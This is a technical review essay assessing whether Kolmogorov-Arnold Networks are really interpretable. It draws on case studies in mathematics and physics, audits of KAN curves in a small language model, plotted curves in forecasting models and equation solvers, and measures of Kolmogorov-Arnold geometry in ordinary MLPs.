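In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025) studied an open problem in algebra. (Ruehle also worked on the original KAN paper.) Kronecker coefficients are whole numbers that describe how the basic symmetries of a set of $n$ objects combine. Each coefficient is determined by three partitions of $n$, or ways of writing $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers. Mathematicians had been looking for a counting rule for the coefficients since 1938, and even deciding whether one is zero is computationally hard in general.

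Lee had summarised the three partitions in one number $b$, calculated from how much each partition differs from all the others. Butbaia and colleagues trained a [1,1] KAN, which is a single curve, to predict from $b$ whether the coefficient is zero. For $n$ from 6 to 14, the curve was close to a falling straight line that crossed zero near the average of $b$. They simplified it to a rule that a person can apply by hand, which predicts a nonzero coefficient when $b$ is below average. The rule is right in about 83% of cases. For $n=14$, always answering "nonzero" would be right 67% of the time.

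Butbaia and colleagues checked this reading against other methods. Logistic regression with two parameters also reached about 83%, and no cut-off on $b$ can do much better than 85%. But the average may have no special role. For $n=14$ it is about 72, whereas logistic regression puts the boundary at 85 and the best cut-off is near 80. The learned curves were also shifted slightly from the average, by an amount that grew with $n$, and they set this shift to zero to get their rule. They leave open why the average works as well as it does.

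Symbolic regression with PySR gave a formula in $b$ with three cosines, a sine, two logarithms, a square root and a cube, again with about 83% accuracy. The formula uses only named functions, but it is useless as an explanation because a straight line works equally well.

KANs that received the full partitions did better with more layers. For $n=12$, networks with one hidden layer reached 83% and those with two reached 89%, while a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reached 99.4%. The curves that people could read therefore leave out most of what determines the answer. The KANs relied mainly on the first half of each partition, whereas gradient saliency on an ordinary network highlighted the first few and last few entries. Both results can be right because a partition's entries are in descending order and add up to $n$, which means that knowing some entries limits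 what the others can be.

### What the experts supplied

In all these studies, people narrowed the problem before training the network. Davis (2021) reviewed the original knot result in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*. Mathematicians chose the invariants, built the dataset, invented the natural slope, looked for counterexamples and proved the theorem. The network showed only that a relation existed and that three inputs accounted for most of it, and Davis argued that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have shown the same.

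A tool that only suggests where to look doesn't have to meet every standard of interpretability. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that the network played no part in justifying the knot theorem, so it did not matter that nobody understood the network. By the same reasoning, a KAN's curves can help a mathematician even if another training run would have given different ones. The curves could also show the shape of each effect, which a list of important inputs doesn't. Among the knot invariants, for example, three recognizable logarithms pointed directly to a product. The natural slope is a more discouraging example, since the relation mixes its inputs in a way that separate curves don't reveal.

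Some rediscoveries also say less than they seem to. *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) recovers a 1960s formula for the masses of eight related particles, including the proton and neutron. It depends on two properties of each particle, isospin $I$ and hypercharge $Y$, and the KAN version is

$$-188.26\,Y+39.14\,I(I+1)-17.03\,Y^2+1115.50.$$

The eight particles have only four different combinations of $I$ and $Y$. This expression has four coefficients, so it could match the average mass for each combination whatever the masses were. The original formula has only three free coefficients, because it fixes the coefficient of $Y^2$ at minus a quarter of the coefficient of $I(I+1)$. Under that rule, the coefficient of $Y^2$ here would be −9.8 instead of −17.0.

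The best candidate for a new result is *Discovery of an explicit closure dispersion model for contrast-agent transport in arteries* (2026). Doctors inject contrast agents to make blood vessels visible in scans. A simplified model of how these agents spread needs extra terms, called closures, to account for the details it leaves out, and the form of these terms was not known beforehand. The researchers trained a modified KAN and replaced its learned curves with explicit expressions. They initialized the first-layer edges as logarithms, which made it easier to find how the closures depend on the balance between flow and diffusion. The resulting formula is new, but it is a practical approximation, and much of its form was suggested in advance.

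None of these studies shows a KAN curve leading to a new theorem or law of nature. The new theorem about knots came from work with an ordinary MLP, more than two years before KANs appeared.

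## Audits of edge functions in larger trained networks

In most of the case studies, people could inspect every curve that mattered. In a language model, a program has to inspect the curves, and Alves and Vicente tested how much this can reveal.

### A language model made of curves

Alves and Vicente's main model is a transformer with about ten million parameters. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 384 numbers. Attention layers pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token's list separately. The model has six ordinary attention layers and six feed-forward layers, each of which is a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs. Each KAN layer therefore has 147,456 edge functions, and the 884,736 edge functions in all six contain a little over half of the model's parameters. Alves and Vicente trained the model on 60,000 prompts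 and replies written in the character of a fish.

Each edge function is a SiLU plus a spline on only two intervals, so six trained numbers determine it. The audit program uses these numbers to compute each function's value at 200 points across its grid and slightly beyond, then summarises the functions in three ways.

The nonlinearity score compares a curve $f$ with the straight line that fits it best:

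$$\text{score}(f)=\frac{\|f-f_{\text{line}}\|}{\|f\|},$$

where the bars measure overall size, as the root of the summed squares. A straight line scores 0, and $x^2$ between −1 and 1 scores 0.67. Alves and Vicente count a curve as nonlinear if it scores above 0.1, and 87.8% of the curves did. Only 0.4% were effectively inactive.

Functional principal component analysis measures how varied the curves are by looking for a few basic shapes that can be mixed to reproduce them all. Here, four shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in every layer.

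Finally, they took the 50 most active curves in each layer, 300 in total, and fitted six formulas to each one: a line, a quadratic, a cubic, two S-shaped functions and $x$ times SiLU. For 93.3% of these curves, the best formula explained more than 99% of the variation. Most of the best fits were cubics.

The model has nearly a million curves, most of them bent. They share a few basic shapes, and short formulas describe the most active ones well. Some of these properties, which make the network seem very readable, are present before training starts.

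### What was there before training

On a second set of training texts, 88.4% of the trained model's curves were nonlinear, compared with 88.7% in an untrained control network with random parameters. The high share is therefore not evidence of what the model learned. Even an untrained network should have many nonlinear curves, because every edge contains a SiLU, which by itself scores about 0.23 between −1 and 1.

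The four basic shapes also come from the design. Every curve is a mixture of the same six functions (five bumps and the SiLU), so six shapes would always be enough. In an untrained network, four account for 99.9% of the variation. Alves and Vicente themselves attribute the four shapes to the design, and withdraw a lower figure for untrained networks that they reported in an earlier draft.

The formula fits did improve with training. About 63% of the most active curves in an untrained network closely fitted a formula in the library, compared with 93% or more after training. Alves and Vicente conclude that training makes the most active curves smoother. This holds for their model, but the size of the effect depends on how the splines are initialized. Theirs started with sizeable random coefficients. Liu and colleagues start theirs near zero, which leaves almost pure SiLU curves. A cubic fits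 a SiLU very well over a moderate range, so a network initialized this way would probably have passed the test before training.

### Finer grids

Alves and Vicente then trained the same model with finer grids. The validation loss in the table is the average of $-\ln p$ on text not used in training, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. The third column converts this loss back into a probability, the geometric mean of $p$.

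| Grid size | Validation loss | Probability of the correct token | Variation covered by four shapes | The same, untrained | Most active curves that fit a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 75% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 73% | 91% | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 69% | 75% | 65% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 5% | 62% | – | 1% |

With five intervals instead of two, the formulas fit fewer than a fifth of the most active curves. The model with 20 intervals never trained properly, even with twice the usual number of steps, so its row is weak evidence about readability.

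Alves and Vicente call the first three losses comparable, and conclude that finer grids, rather than insufficient training, made the curves harder to summarise. But the gaps between these losses are 0.024 and 0.083, which are not that small by the standards of their own paper, where they call a gap of 0.011 between the grid-2 KAN and an MLP "clearly significant". Grid-2 models trained from different random seeds differed by only about 0.0005. Deleting the less active half of the curves in a grid-2 model raises its loss to 0.355, which is still lower than the intact grid-10 model's.

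Their reading also has good support, at least for the step from grid size 2 to 5. A simple model that predicts each token from the previous one has a loss of 3.55, so all three KANs had learned most of what there was to learn. The fall in the fits also doesn't follow the loss. Most of it comes between grid sizes 2 and 5, where the loss rises by 0.024. Between 5 and 10 the loss rises by 0.059, but the fits fall by only about five more percentage points. The structure of splines predicts this pattern. A cubic has four free coefficients and a cubic spline on two intervals has five, so a grid-2 spline is always close to being a cubic. The spline has eight coefficients on five intervals and 13 on ten.

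The grid-10 result is weaker evidence, since that model is clearly worse and its curves may be rough partly because it was hard to train. One could check this by stopping a grid-2 model's training early, while its loss is still 0.371, and auditing its curves. It would also help to know how many untrained curves fit a formula on the finer grids, since Alves and Vicente report that number only for grid size 2.

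Finer grids made this model's predictions worse, so anyone building it would choose two intervals anyway. But the curves in the grid-2 model are simple largely because two intervals allow little else. In the tests on known formulas, refining the grid could bring a curve closer to a real sine or logarithm. The connections in a language model have no such target functions, and finer grids made their curves more irregular.

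### Other seeds and another corpus

Repeating the audit with three random seeds barely changed the summary figures. The share of nonlinear curves ranged from 88.25% to 88.43%. Alves and Vicente also trained five models on BabyLM, a collection of about ten million words that includes transcribed speech and speech addressed to children. These models had a vocabulary more than three times as large and learned to predict every token instead of only the replies. Of their most active curves, 92.8% fitted a formula closely, compared with 64.3% in an untrained model.

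This shows that the results weren't peculiar to the fish data, but it doesn't show that two training runs learn the same curves. Two networks can have the same percentage of nonlinear curves even if those curves do different things. The untrained network also has nearly the same percentage, so agreement between seeds on that measure is weak evidence of stability.

### Deleting curves

Alves and Vicente also used the audit to choose which curves to remove. They ranked all 884,736 by activity, which the program calculates from the curves alone, and set the least active ones to zero. For comparison, they took an MLP version of the model and deleted the hidden units in its feed-forward layers that had the smallest activations on real data. They also tried random deletions in both models. The table shows how much the loss increased.

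| Share deleted | KAN, least active curves | KAN, random curves | MLP, least active neurons | MLP, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

The activity ranking is a good guide to which curves to delete. Deleting 30% of the curves at random does about 25 times as much damage as deleting the least active 30%. Computing the ranking doesn't require running the model on data.

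However, Alves and Vicente point out that the MLP can lose a quarter of its neurons with almost as little harm. Up to 20%, it hardly matters which neurons are deleted. At 30% the choice begins to matter, and deleting the neurons with the smallest weights raises the loss by 0.072, compared with 0.011 for random ones. The KAN's small advantage may also come from the type of deletion, since removing single connections allows finer choices than removing whole neurons. Pruning also does little to make this KAN easier for a person to interpret, because more than 660,000 curves remain after a quarter are removed.

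### The variants that keep up with an MLP

Alves and Vicente compared several designs on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should give a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. Two kinds of MLP and two kinds of KAN all scored between 62.4% and 63.1% on 59,875 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The small differences did not hold on a supplementary test, where the plain MLP scored highest.

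The two KANs in this close group keep the weight matrices of an MLP and learn a few activation functions, each shared by a whole group of units. Unlike the kind that the audit examined, they have no separate curve for each connection. The spline KAN, which has these curves, scored only about 59% on a shorter version of the test. It also took nearly twice as long as the MLP to train on the fish data. In a larger model of about 125 million parameters, a design with a tiny MLP on every connection predicted text clearly worse than an ordinary MLP. So far, the designs that match MLPs on language lack the separate curves that were supposed to make KANs readable.

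### From curves to behaviour

Suppose someone wants to know why the fish model ended a reply with a particular word. The audit gives them every feed-forward curve exactly. They pick one in the third layer and see that it rises steeply when its input exceeds 0.4. That input is one of the 384 numbers for the current token, and no one has established what it represents. The curve's output is one of 384 contributions to another unlabelled number.

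A single feed-forward layer is additive, which is the easiest case to interpret, but the rest of the network makes it harder. Attention layers, which the audit doesn't cover, mix numbers from different tokens, and five other feed-forward layers transform the results. The input to a deep edge is already a mixture, and in this network it depends on all the text so far. *CVKAN* (2025), which extends KANs to complex numbers, describes depth as a general limitation because a deeper network is harder to understand from its parts.

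Alves and Vicente present KAN curves as an alternative to studying individual neurons, which are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But KAN curves also take hidden activations as inputs, and nothing in the design stops one activation from representing several things, in which case even a simple curve applied to it has no simple meaning.

Researchers have to change the curves to see how they affect the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe several such tests, which they developed for other networks. Activation patching runs the model on one input but replaces part of its internal state with values recorded on another input. Path patching does the same to the signal on a single connection, and suits KANs well because each connection has its own curve.

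Suppose a group of 50 curves seems to make the model choose a plural verb after a plural noun. To test whether the group is necessary, one replaces the curves' outputs with reference values, such as their averages. If the model's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the group has a necessity score of $1-0.2/0.8=0.75$. To test whether the group is sufficient, one keeps it and replaces everything else. If the model then scores 0.6, the group alone preserves $0.6/0.8=0.75$ of the behaviour. One should also check that the changes have little effect on other tasks, and that 50 random curves don't give similar results.

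The pruning experiment is also an intervention, but it measures the average loss over all the test data, so it shows which curves the model can generally do without, not which ones produce a given behaviour. Alves and Vicente acknowledge that claims about the causes of behaviour would need separate interventions. The audit provides a complete list of parts to intervene on, with an exact description of each.

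### Plots in a forecasting model and in equation solvers

Most papers that use KANs plot a few of the curves rather than summarising all of them. *DecompKAN* (Mysore, 2026) describes a model that forecasts time series such as weather readings and signals from body sensors. The model splits each series into a slow trend and the remaining fluctuations, and processes each part with a separate KAN. In the version used for the weather plots, the first layer of each KAN has 83,968 edge functions.

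Mysore plots the eight edge functions with the largest output range. On weather data many of the curves oscillate, while on data from body sensors most look like thresholds. Mysore takes this as a sign that the networks adapt their curves to the type of data. That may be so, but eight curves are about 0.01% of those in the layer, and choosing the ones with the largest range favours dramatic shapes.

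The horizontal axes are a bigger problem. Before the KAN receives the data, the model cuts each series into overlapping stretches of 16 readings and converts each stretch into 32 learned mixtures of those readings. A step in a curve is therefore not a threshold in heart rate or temperature. Mysore says that relating the curves to the original measurements would take further analysis, but also suggests that experts could inspect any curve to judge whether it is physically plausible. They can't do that when the curve's input has no known physical meaning.

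The model doesn't depend much on the curves either. When Mysore replaced the KANs with linear layers, the error rose by 2.5% on the weather data but fell by 1.4% and 2.8% on two sets of readings from electrical transformers. Most of the model's accuracy comes from how it prepares the data.

Patukuri, Rao and Mallikarjunaiah (2026), in *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs*, avoid the problem with the axes. They train small networks to solve differential equations, and the input is the coordinate where the solution is evaluated, rescaled to between −1 and 1. Their spline KAN has the shape [1,5,1], with ten edges and 80 parameters in most cases. They plot all ten curves for a problem about airflow over a wedge. For each of their five test equations, between 65% and 95% of the edges closely match one of eight simple formulas. Their grids have only three intervals, so some of this simplicity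 probably comes from the grid again.

These plots are easy to look at, and the first five have a meaningful axis. But the network computes a function of one variable, which can be plotted directly. The five hidden nodes split that function into five parts that need not correspond to anything in the equation, and with a single input the parts can be chosen in infinitely many ways. For one of the test equations, the exact solution is $1/(1+x)$, which is easier to understand than a sum of five nested curves.

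Patukuri and colleagues write that an MLP offers no equivalent view, because none of the 8,513 weights in theirs is a function of the input. But each neuron in its first hidden layer is a function of the input, and one could plot it. The MLP was also much larger than it had to be on four of the five problems, where MLPs with 53 to 169 parameters reached similar or lower errors. The smallest of these has four neurons per layer.

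The forecasting model and the equation solvers are opposite cases of the same difficulty. Curves are readable when the network is small and their inputs mean something, but there may be simpler ways to see what such a network does. In a network large enough to need explaining, few curves have inputs that mean anything to a reader.

### Reviews of the claim

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical review of the field, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) consider a KAN's interpretability genuine when it learns a mathematical formula, because its curves often correspond to recognisable operations. They call it "largely illusory" in language tasks, because the curves rarely correspond to anything meaningful in language.

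The audit fits this verdict, but the review offers little evidence for it. Hou and colleagues argue that language consists of separate symbols, which are poorly suited to smooth curves, and they cite accuracy comparisons in which KANs score 79.95% on language tasks and MLPs 80.45%. These scores don't measure whether anyone can read the curves. Hou and colleagues also repeatedly and wrongly claim that the number of spline parameters grows exponentially with the number of inputs, although their own formula for a KAN layer shows linear growth.

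In their survey of interpretability research, Barez and colleagues view the idea more favourably. They credit KANs with making it possible to extract formulas, and see them as an ambitious direction for networks whose parameters have mathematical meaning. The main limitation they list is that "Scalability to LLMs [large language models] is unproven". They also stress that the parts of a network, whether researchers extract them afterwards or design them in, are only units of analysis, and that an explanation has to include how those units interact.

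### Whether people predict better

The survey also describes a direct test of whether an explanation helps people. One group sees the explanation and another does not, and both predict what the model will do with new inputs. The benefit is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. In other versions, people try to find and repair errors in the model, or researchers check whether different people interpret the same explanation the same way.

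There seems to be no published test of this kind for KANs. Liu and colleagues supported their claim about human users only with the imaginary user Alice and with problems that experts had already solved. Alves and Vicente's study had no human participants and used measures of simplicity in place of a reader's judgement.

A fair test would have to give the comparison group plots of the model's output against one input with the others held fixed, since these can be made for any model. The test would then show whether a KAN's internal curves add anything to such plots. For a network like the three-edge example, they very likely would, since a person can read a value off each curve and calculate the output by hand. With five hidden nodes and two inputs, the same calculation takes 15 readings, and small errors in the first ten carry over into the last five. Barez and colleagues warn that the choice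 of participants matters too, because an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in the subject, and vice versa.

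## Theorem-like geometry in ordinary networks

KANs copy their layout from the theorem, but an ordinary network might come to resemble the theorem without being designed to. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, proposed looking for this resemblance. Freedman accepts that the theorem's rough functions seem impossible to train, but sees a useful idea in its proof, where the inner functions arrange the input points so that the outer functions become easy to find. Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, tested whether MLPs with one hidden layer learn such an arrangement through ordinary training. They call the pattern they looked for Kolmogorov-Arnold geometry.

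### A table of sensitivities

The inner map turns an input point into a list of hidden values. Its Jacobian at that point is a table with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input. Each entry is the slope of one hidden value with respect to one input while the other inputs stay fixed.

For the theorem with two inputs, the table has five rows and two columns. Each coordinate of a point lies on a road in at most one of the five towns, and an inner function climbs only on the roads. Each column therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Written sideways to save space, a typical table is

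$$J^{\mathsf T}=\begin{pmatrix}0&a&0&0&0\\0&0&0&b&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At least three of the five hidden values don't respond to small changes in the input, and which ones don't varies from point to point. This pattern requires Lipschitz inner functions like those of Actor and Knepley. Köppen's function has zero slope at almost every point, so it would give a table of zeros there.

In an MLP, hidden unit $j$ computes $\sigma(z_j)$, where $z_j$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Freedman and Mulligan used the activation function GELU, which is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. If $A_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$, the entries of the Jacobian are

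$$J_{ji}=\sigma'(z_j)\,A_{ji}.$$

A row can be close to zero for two reasons. If the unit's weights are tiny, the unit is dead and its output barely changes with any input. If $\sigma'(z_j)$ is tiny, the unit is inactive at this input but may respond at another, as the theorem's inner sums do.

Take three hidden units with $z_1=2x+y-0.5$, $z_2=x+3y-1$ and $z_3=-3x-3y$. At $x=y=0.5$ the Jacobian is in the last two columns:

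| Unit | $z$ | $\sigma'(z)$ | Sensitivity to $x$ | Sensitivity to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 2.167 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.083 | 1.083 | 3.250 |
| 3 | −3 | −0.012 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

Unit 3 is nearly inactive here. At $x=1$ and $y=-1$, the values of $z$ are 0.5, −3 and 0, so unit 2 is nearly inactive instead.

### Rows, minors and rotations

Rows close to zero are the first sign of the geometry. The second concerns the minors, which are the determinants of the square tables that we get by choosing some rows and equally many columns. For units 1 and 2 the minor is

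$$2.167\times3.250-1.083\times1.083=5.87.$$

If the input moves around a tiny square, the values of these two units trace out an area 5.87 times as large. The minor for units 1 and 3 has size 0.04, and the one for units 2 and 3 has size 0.08, so a single minor accounts for 98% of the total. Minors show the effect of an inactive unit more strongly than single entries do, because unit 3 has only a third of the entries in the Jacobian but appears in two of the three minors. A minor can also be zero when both units are active, if their responses are proportional, as with the rows $(2,1)$ and $(4,2)$.

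Freedman and Mulligan measure the concentration of the minors with the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\sum_i|M_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i M_i^2}},$$

where the $M_i$ are all the minors of a given size. If $K$ minors are equally large and the rest are zero, the ratio is $\sqrt K$. In the example it is 1.02, and the possible range is from 1 to $\sqrt3$, or 1.73.

The third sign is alignment with individual hidden units. A rotation that mixes the units leaves the sum of the squared minors unchanged, but it usually spreads a large minor over several groups of units. For example, rotating units 2 and 3 by 45 degrees replaces the minor of 5.87 with two of 4.18 and 4.12. Freedman and Mulligan divide the largest minor by its average over 400 random rotations. In their example with seven units and three inputs, the ratio for minors of size 3 is 2.61 when three of the units each copy one input and the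 other four do nothing. It is 0.84 for a Jacobian of random numbers from a normal distribution.

### Three inputs and up to 32 hidden units

The main task was to learn $\sin(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)\sin(\pi x_3)$ from 1,000 examples. This function is a smooth analogue of XOR, because the sign of the output depends on the signs of all three inputs together. For comparison, Freedman and Mulligan also trained networks on a linear function and on random numbers unrelated to the inputs. They used 4, 8, 16 or 32 hidden units and four random seeds, and networks for different tasks started from identical weights.

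The table gives the averages for 32 hidden units and minors of size 3. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the training data that the network accounts for. The cutoff for "near zero" is set so that about 3.1% of the minors fall below it before training.

| Network | $R^2$ | Minors near zero | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.1% | 27.3 |
| Trained on the product of sines | 0.985 | 12.3% | 16.2 |
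| Trained on the linear function | 1.000 | 3.7% | 26.6 |
| Trained on random numbers | 0.021 | 4.9% | 21.0 |

Training on the product of sines quadrupled the share of minors near zero and cut the participation ratio by 40%. Training on the linear function had almost no effect. Training on random numbers cut the participation ratio by 23%, more than half the drop for the product of sines, although Freedman and Mulligan describe these networks as similar to untrained ones.

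Training clearly concentrates the minors, but the networks remain far from the theorem's pattern, which would leave at most one of the 4,960 minors of size 3 nonzero. The participation ratio of 16.2 after training is what about 260 equal nonzero minors would give, compared with about 740 before training. The individual entries of the Jacobian hardly became more concentrated, with their ratio falling from 6.3 to 6.1.

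The geometry appeared only when the task was neither too easy nor too hard for the network, a range Freedman and Mulligan call the "Goldilocks regime". It emerged during training at an $R^2$ of about 0.5. When they varied the frequency of the sine waves, rows near zero became noticeably more common between about 0.7 and 1.2 times the original frequency. Above 1.2 times, the network had trouble learning the function.

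Rotating the target function so that its waves no longer ran along the input axes had little effect on the rows near zero or the participation ratios. The rotation ratio still rose above its starting value, but it was about an order of magnitude smaller than with the unrotated target, so alignment is the least robust of the three signs.

### Geometry without anything to learn

Those networks updated their weights after every 250 examples. When Freedman and Mulligan used all 1,000 examples for each update, the networks trained on random numbers developed almost the same geometry as those trained on the product of sines, but still predicted poorly.

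Freedman and Mulligan suspected that the hidden layer had put the data into a useful form but that the linear output layer could not use it. To test this, they froze the hidden layer and trained a second network, with its own hidden layer, on the frozen layer's outputs. This network memorised a notable share of the random numbers only when the frozen layer had been trained on all the examples at once. It did worse with an untrained frozen layer, as did a network with a single hidden layer of 264 units. None of the networks could predict new random numbers.

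This is good evidence that the geometry can help a network fit its data. It is also evidence against reading meaning into the geometry, because random numbers contain no rule for a hidden unit to represent.

Freedman and Mulligan write that gradient descent finds a construction similar to Kolmogorov's. The results also have a simpler explanation. To fit a function with many bends, such as the product of sines or a set of random numbers, an MLP needs units that switch on and off within the range of the data, and each unit's response is nearly flat where it is off. A linear function doesn't require this switching. The theorem's inner functions work for every target, so one could test the comparison more directly by freezing a hidden layer trained on one function and using it to fit very different ones.

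### Handwritten digits

A follow-up in November 2025 repeated the measurements on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The networks had two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 units, with five seeds for each width. The geometry again emerged during training, in neighbourhoods of seven pixels, in the full image, and among pixels chosen to be far apart. Networks trained on spatially altered copies of the images showed the same pattern more weakly.

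A first layer with 256 units has about 220 trillion minors of size 3, so the program sampled at most 100 million of them. The follow-up shows that the effect isn't limited to functions of three variables. But the pattern looks much the same in neighbouring and scattered pixels, so it doesn't identify strokes, loops or other features a person would use to describe a digit.

### A score from 0 to 1

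The largest possible participation ratio depends on the number of minors, which makes networks of different widths hard to compare. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, solve this with a family of scores based on entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the total size that minor $i$ carries and $N$ is the number of minors, one of these scores is

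$$C_2=1+\frac{\ln\sum_i p_i^2}{\ln N}=1-\frac{2\ln\text{PR}}{\ln N}.$$

The measure is 0 when all the minors are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. The three-unit example scores 0.96. Other measures in the family give more weight to the small minors or to the largest one.

Fernández and colleagues trained networks with 8 and 32 hidden units on the product of sines. For minors of size 3, the wide networks ended up more concentrated than the narrow ones on a scale that adjusts for the largest possible participation ratio, which is 7.5 for the narrow networks and 70.4 for the wide ones. During training, the narrow networks rose from 0.26 to 0.47 on this scale and the wide ones from 0.12 to 0.64. The unadjusted ratios after training, 3.0 for the narrow networks and 4.9 for the wide ones, would rank them the other way, since a lower ratio means more concentration.

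In the wide networks, the score exceeded 0.2 by the 19th pass through the data, when the predictions were still no better than a constant. It peaked at 0.66 around pass 238 and then slipped to 0.64, while $R^2$ on new data rose from 0.83 at pass 200 to 0.93 at pass 500. More concentration therefore doesn't always go with better performance. Between the two sets of experiments, too, the networks of Fernández and colleagues ended with a far lower participation ratio than Freedman and Mulligan's (4.9 compared with 16.2) but fitted the function less well. Fernández and colleagues used different starting weights, four times as many examples and a fixed training time, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on such choices.

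Some of the concentration came from dead units. Near the peak, an average of 13 of the 32 units had input weights of almost zero, which leaves 969 of the 4,960 minors. If those were as unevenly spread as before training, the score would be about 0.31. By the end only about five units were dead. The same estimate would then give 0.18, so the final score of 0.64 must come mostly from other causes. Units that were inactive at some inputs contributed. Large differences in the weights of live units could also have contributed, by making the same minors larger at every input.

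At the end of training, an average of 11.4% of the hidden units were inactive at a test point, meaning that $|\sigma'|$ was below 0.05. In the theorem's pattern, a network with three inputs and 32 hidden units would have at least 29 inactive units, or 91%.

### What a perfect score would tell a reader

Matching the theorem's pattern exactly would not make a network readable. Suppose that in the five-unit case the only nonzero minor at some point belongs to units 2 and 4. A reader learns that the point is on a road in towns 2 and 4. That is a fact about the grid, which is the same for every target function. Freedman writes that the universal inner map "does not try to learn anything" and only prepares for finding the outer function.

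The measures also leave out most of the theorem's representation. An MLP's hidden units act on mixtures of the inputs instead of single inputs, and the output layer in these experiments is linear, so it has nothing like the theorem's outer functions. Freedman and Mulligan stress that Jacobians describe only fine local texture and are "blind to all large scale information".

Freedman imagines a case in which the geometry would have a meaning. In a network that analyses faces, one layer detects lines and the next has pairs of units for an eye, a nose and a mouth. If only the minors for the nose pair are large, changes in the lines are affecting only the nose detector. But Freedman chose what each pair detects beforehand, and those labels could not have been worked out from the minors. Freedman also notes that a network may spread information over many units, in which case minors calculated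 from individual units could miss that information.

Other methods that use slopes first find meaningful units. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train two dictionaries of features, one for the inputs of a language model's MLP layer and one for its outputs. Only 32 features in each dictionary are active at a time, and a penalty encourages each output feature to depend on few input features. A language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it. The Jacobian between the features was much sparser in trained language models than in randomised ones, so here too training creates local structure. The layer is also nearly linear in these features, so a slope remains informative some distance from where it was measured. This isn't true of the theorem's inner functions, because they bend at every scale.

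Individual neurons can be useful units as well. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a language model. In another task, small groups of neurons handled steps such as mapping a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. The paper interpreted neurons by their effect on the model's behaviour, which a concentration score does not measure.

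Freedman and Mulligan want to understand how networks prepare data for later layers and to make learning faster. They report hints that penalizing the geometry can prevent a network from learning. Encouraging the geometry is harder, because calculating minors during training may take too much computation and encouraging it too early might do harm. They suggest activation functions with a small added wave, such as $x+0.1\sin(10x)$, as a way to promote alignment at the right layer and stage of training with little computation. Success would mean faster training, which one can measure without understanding what any hidden unit represents.
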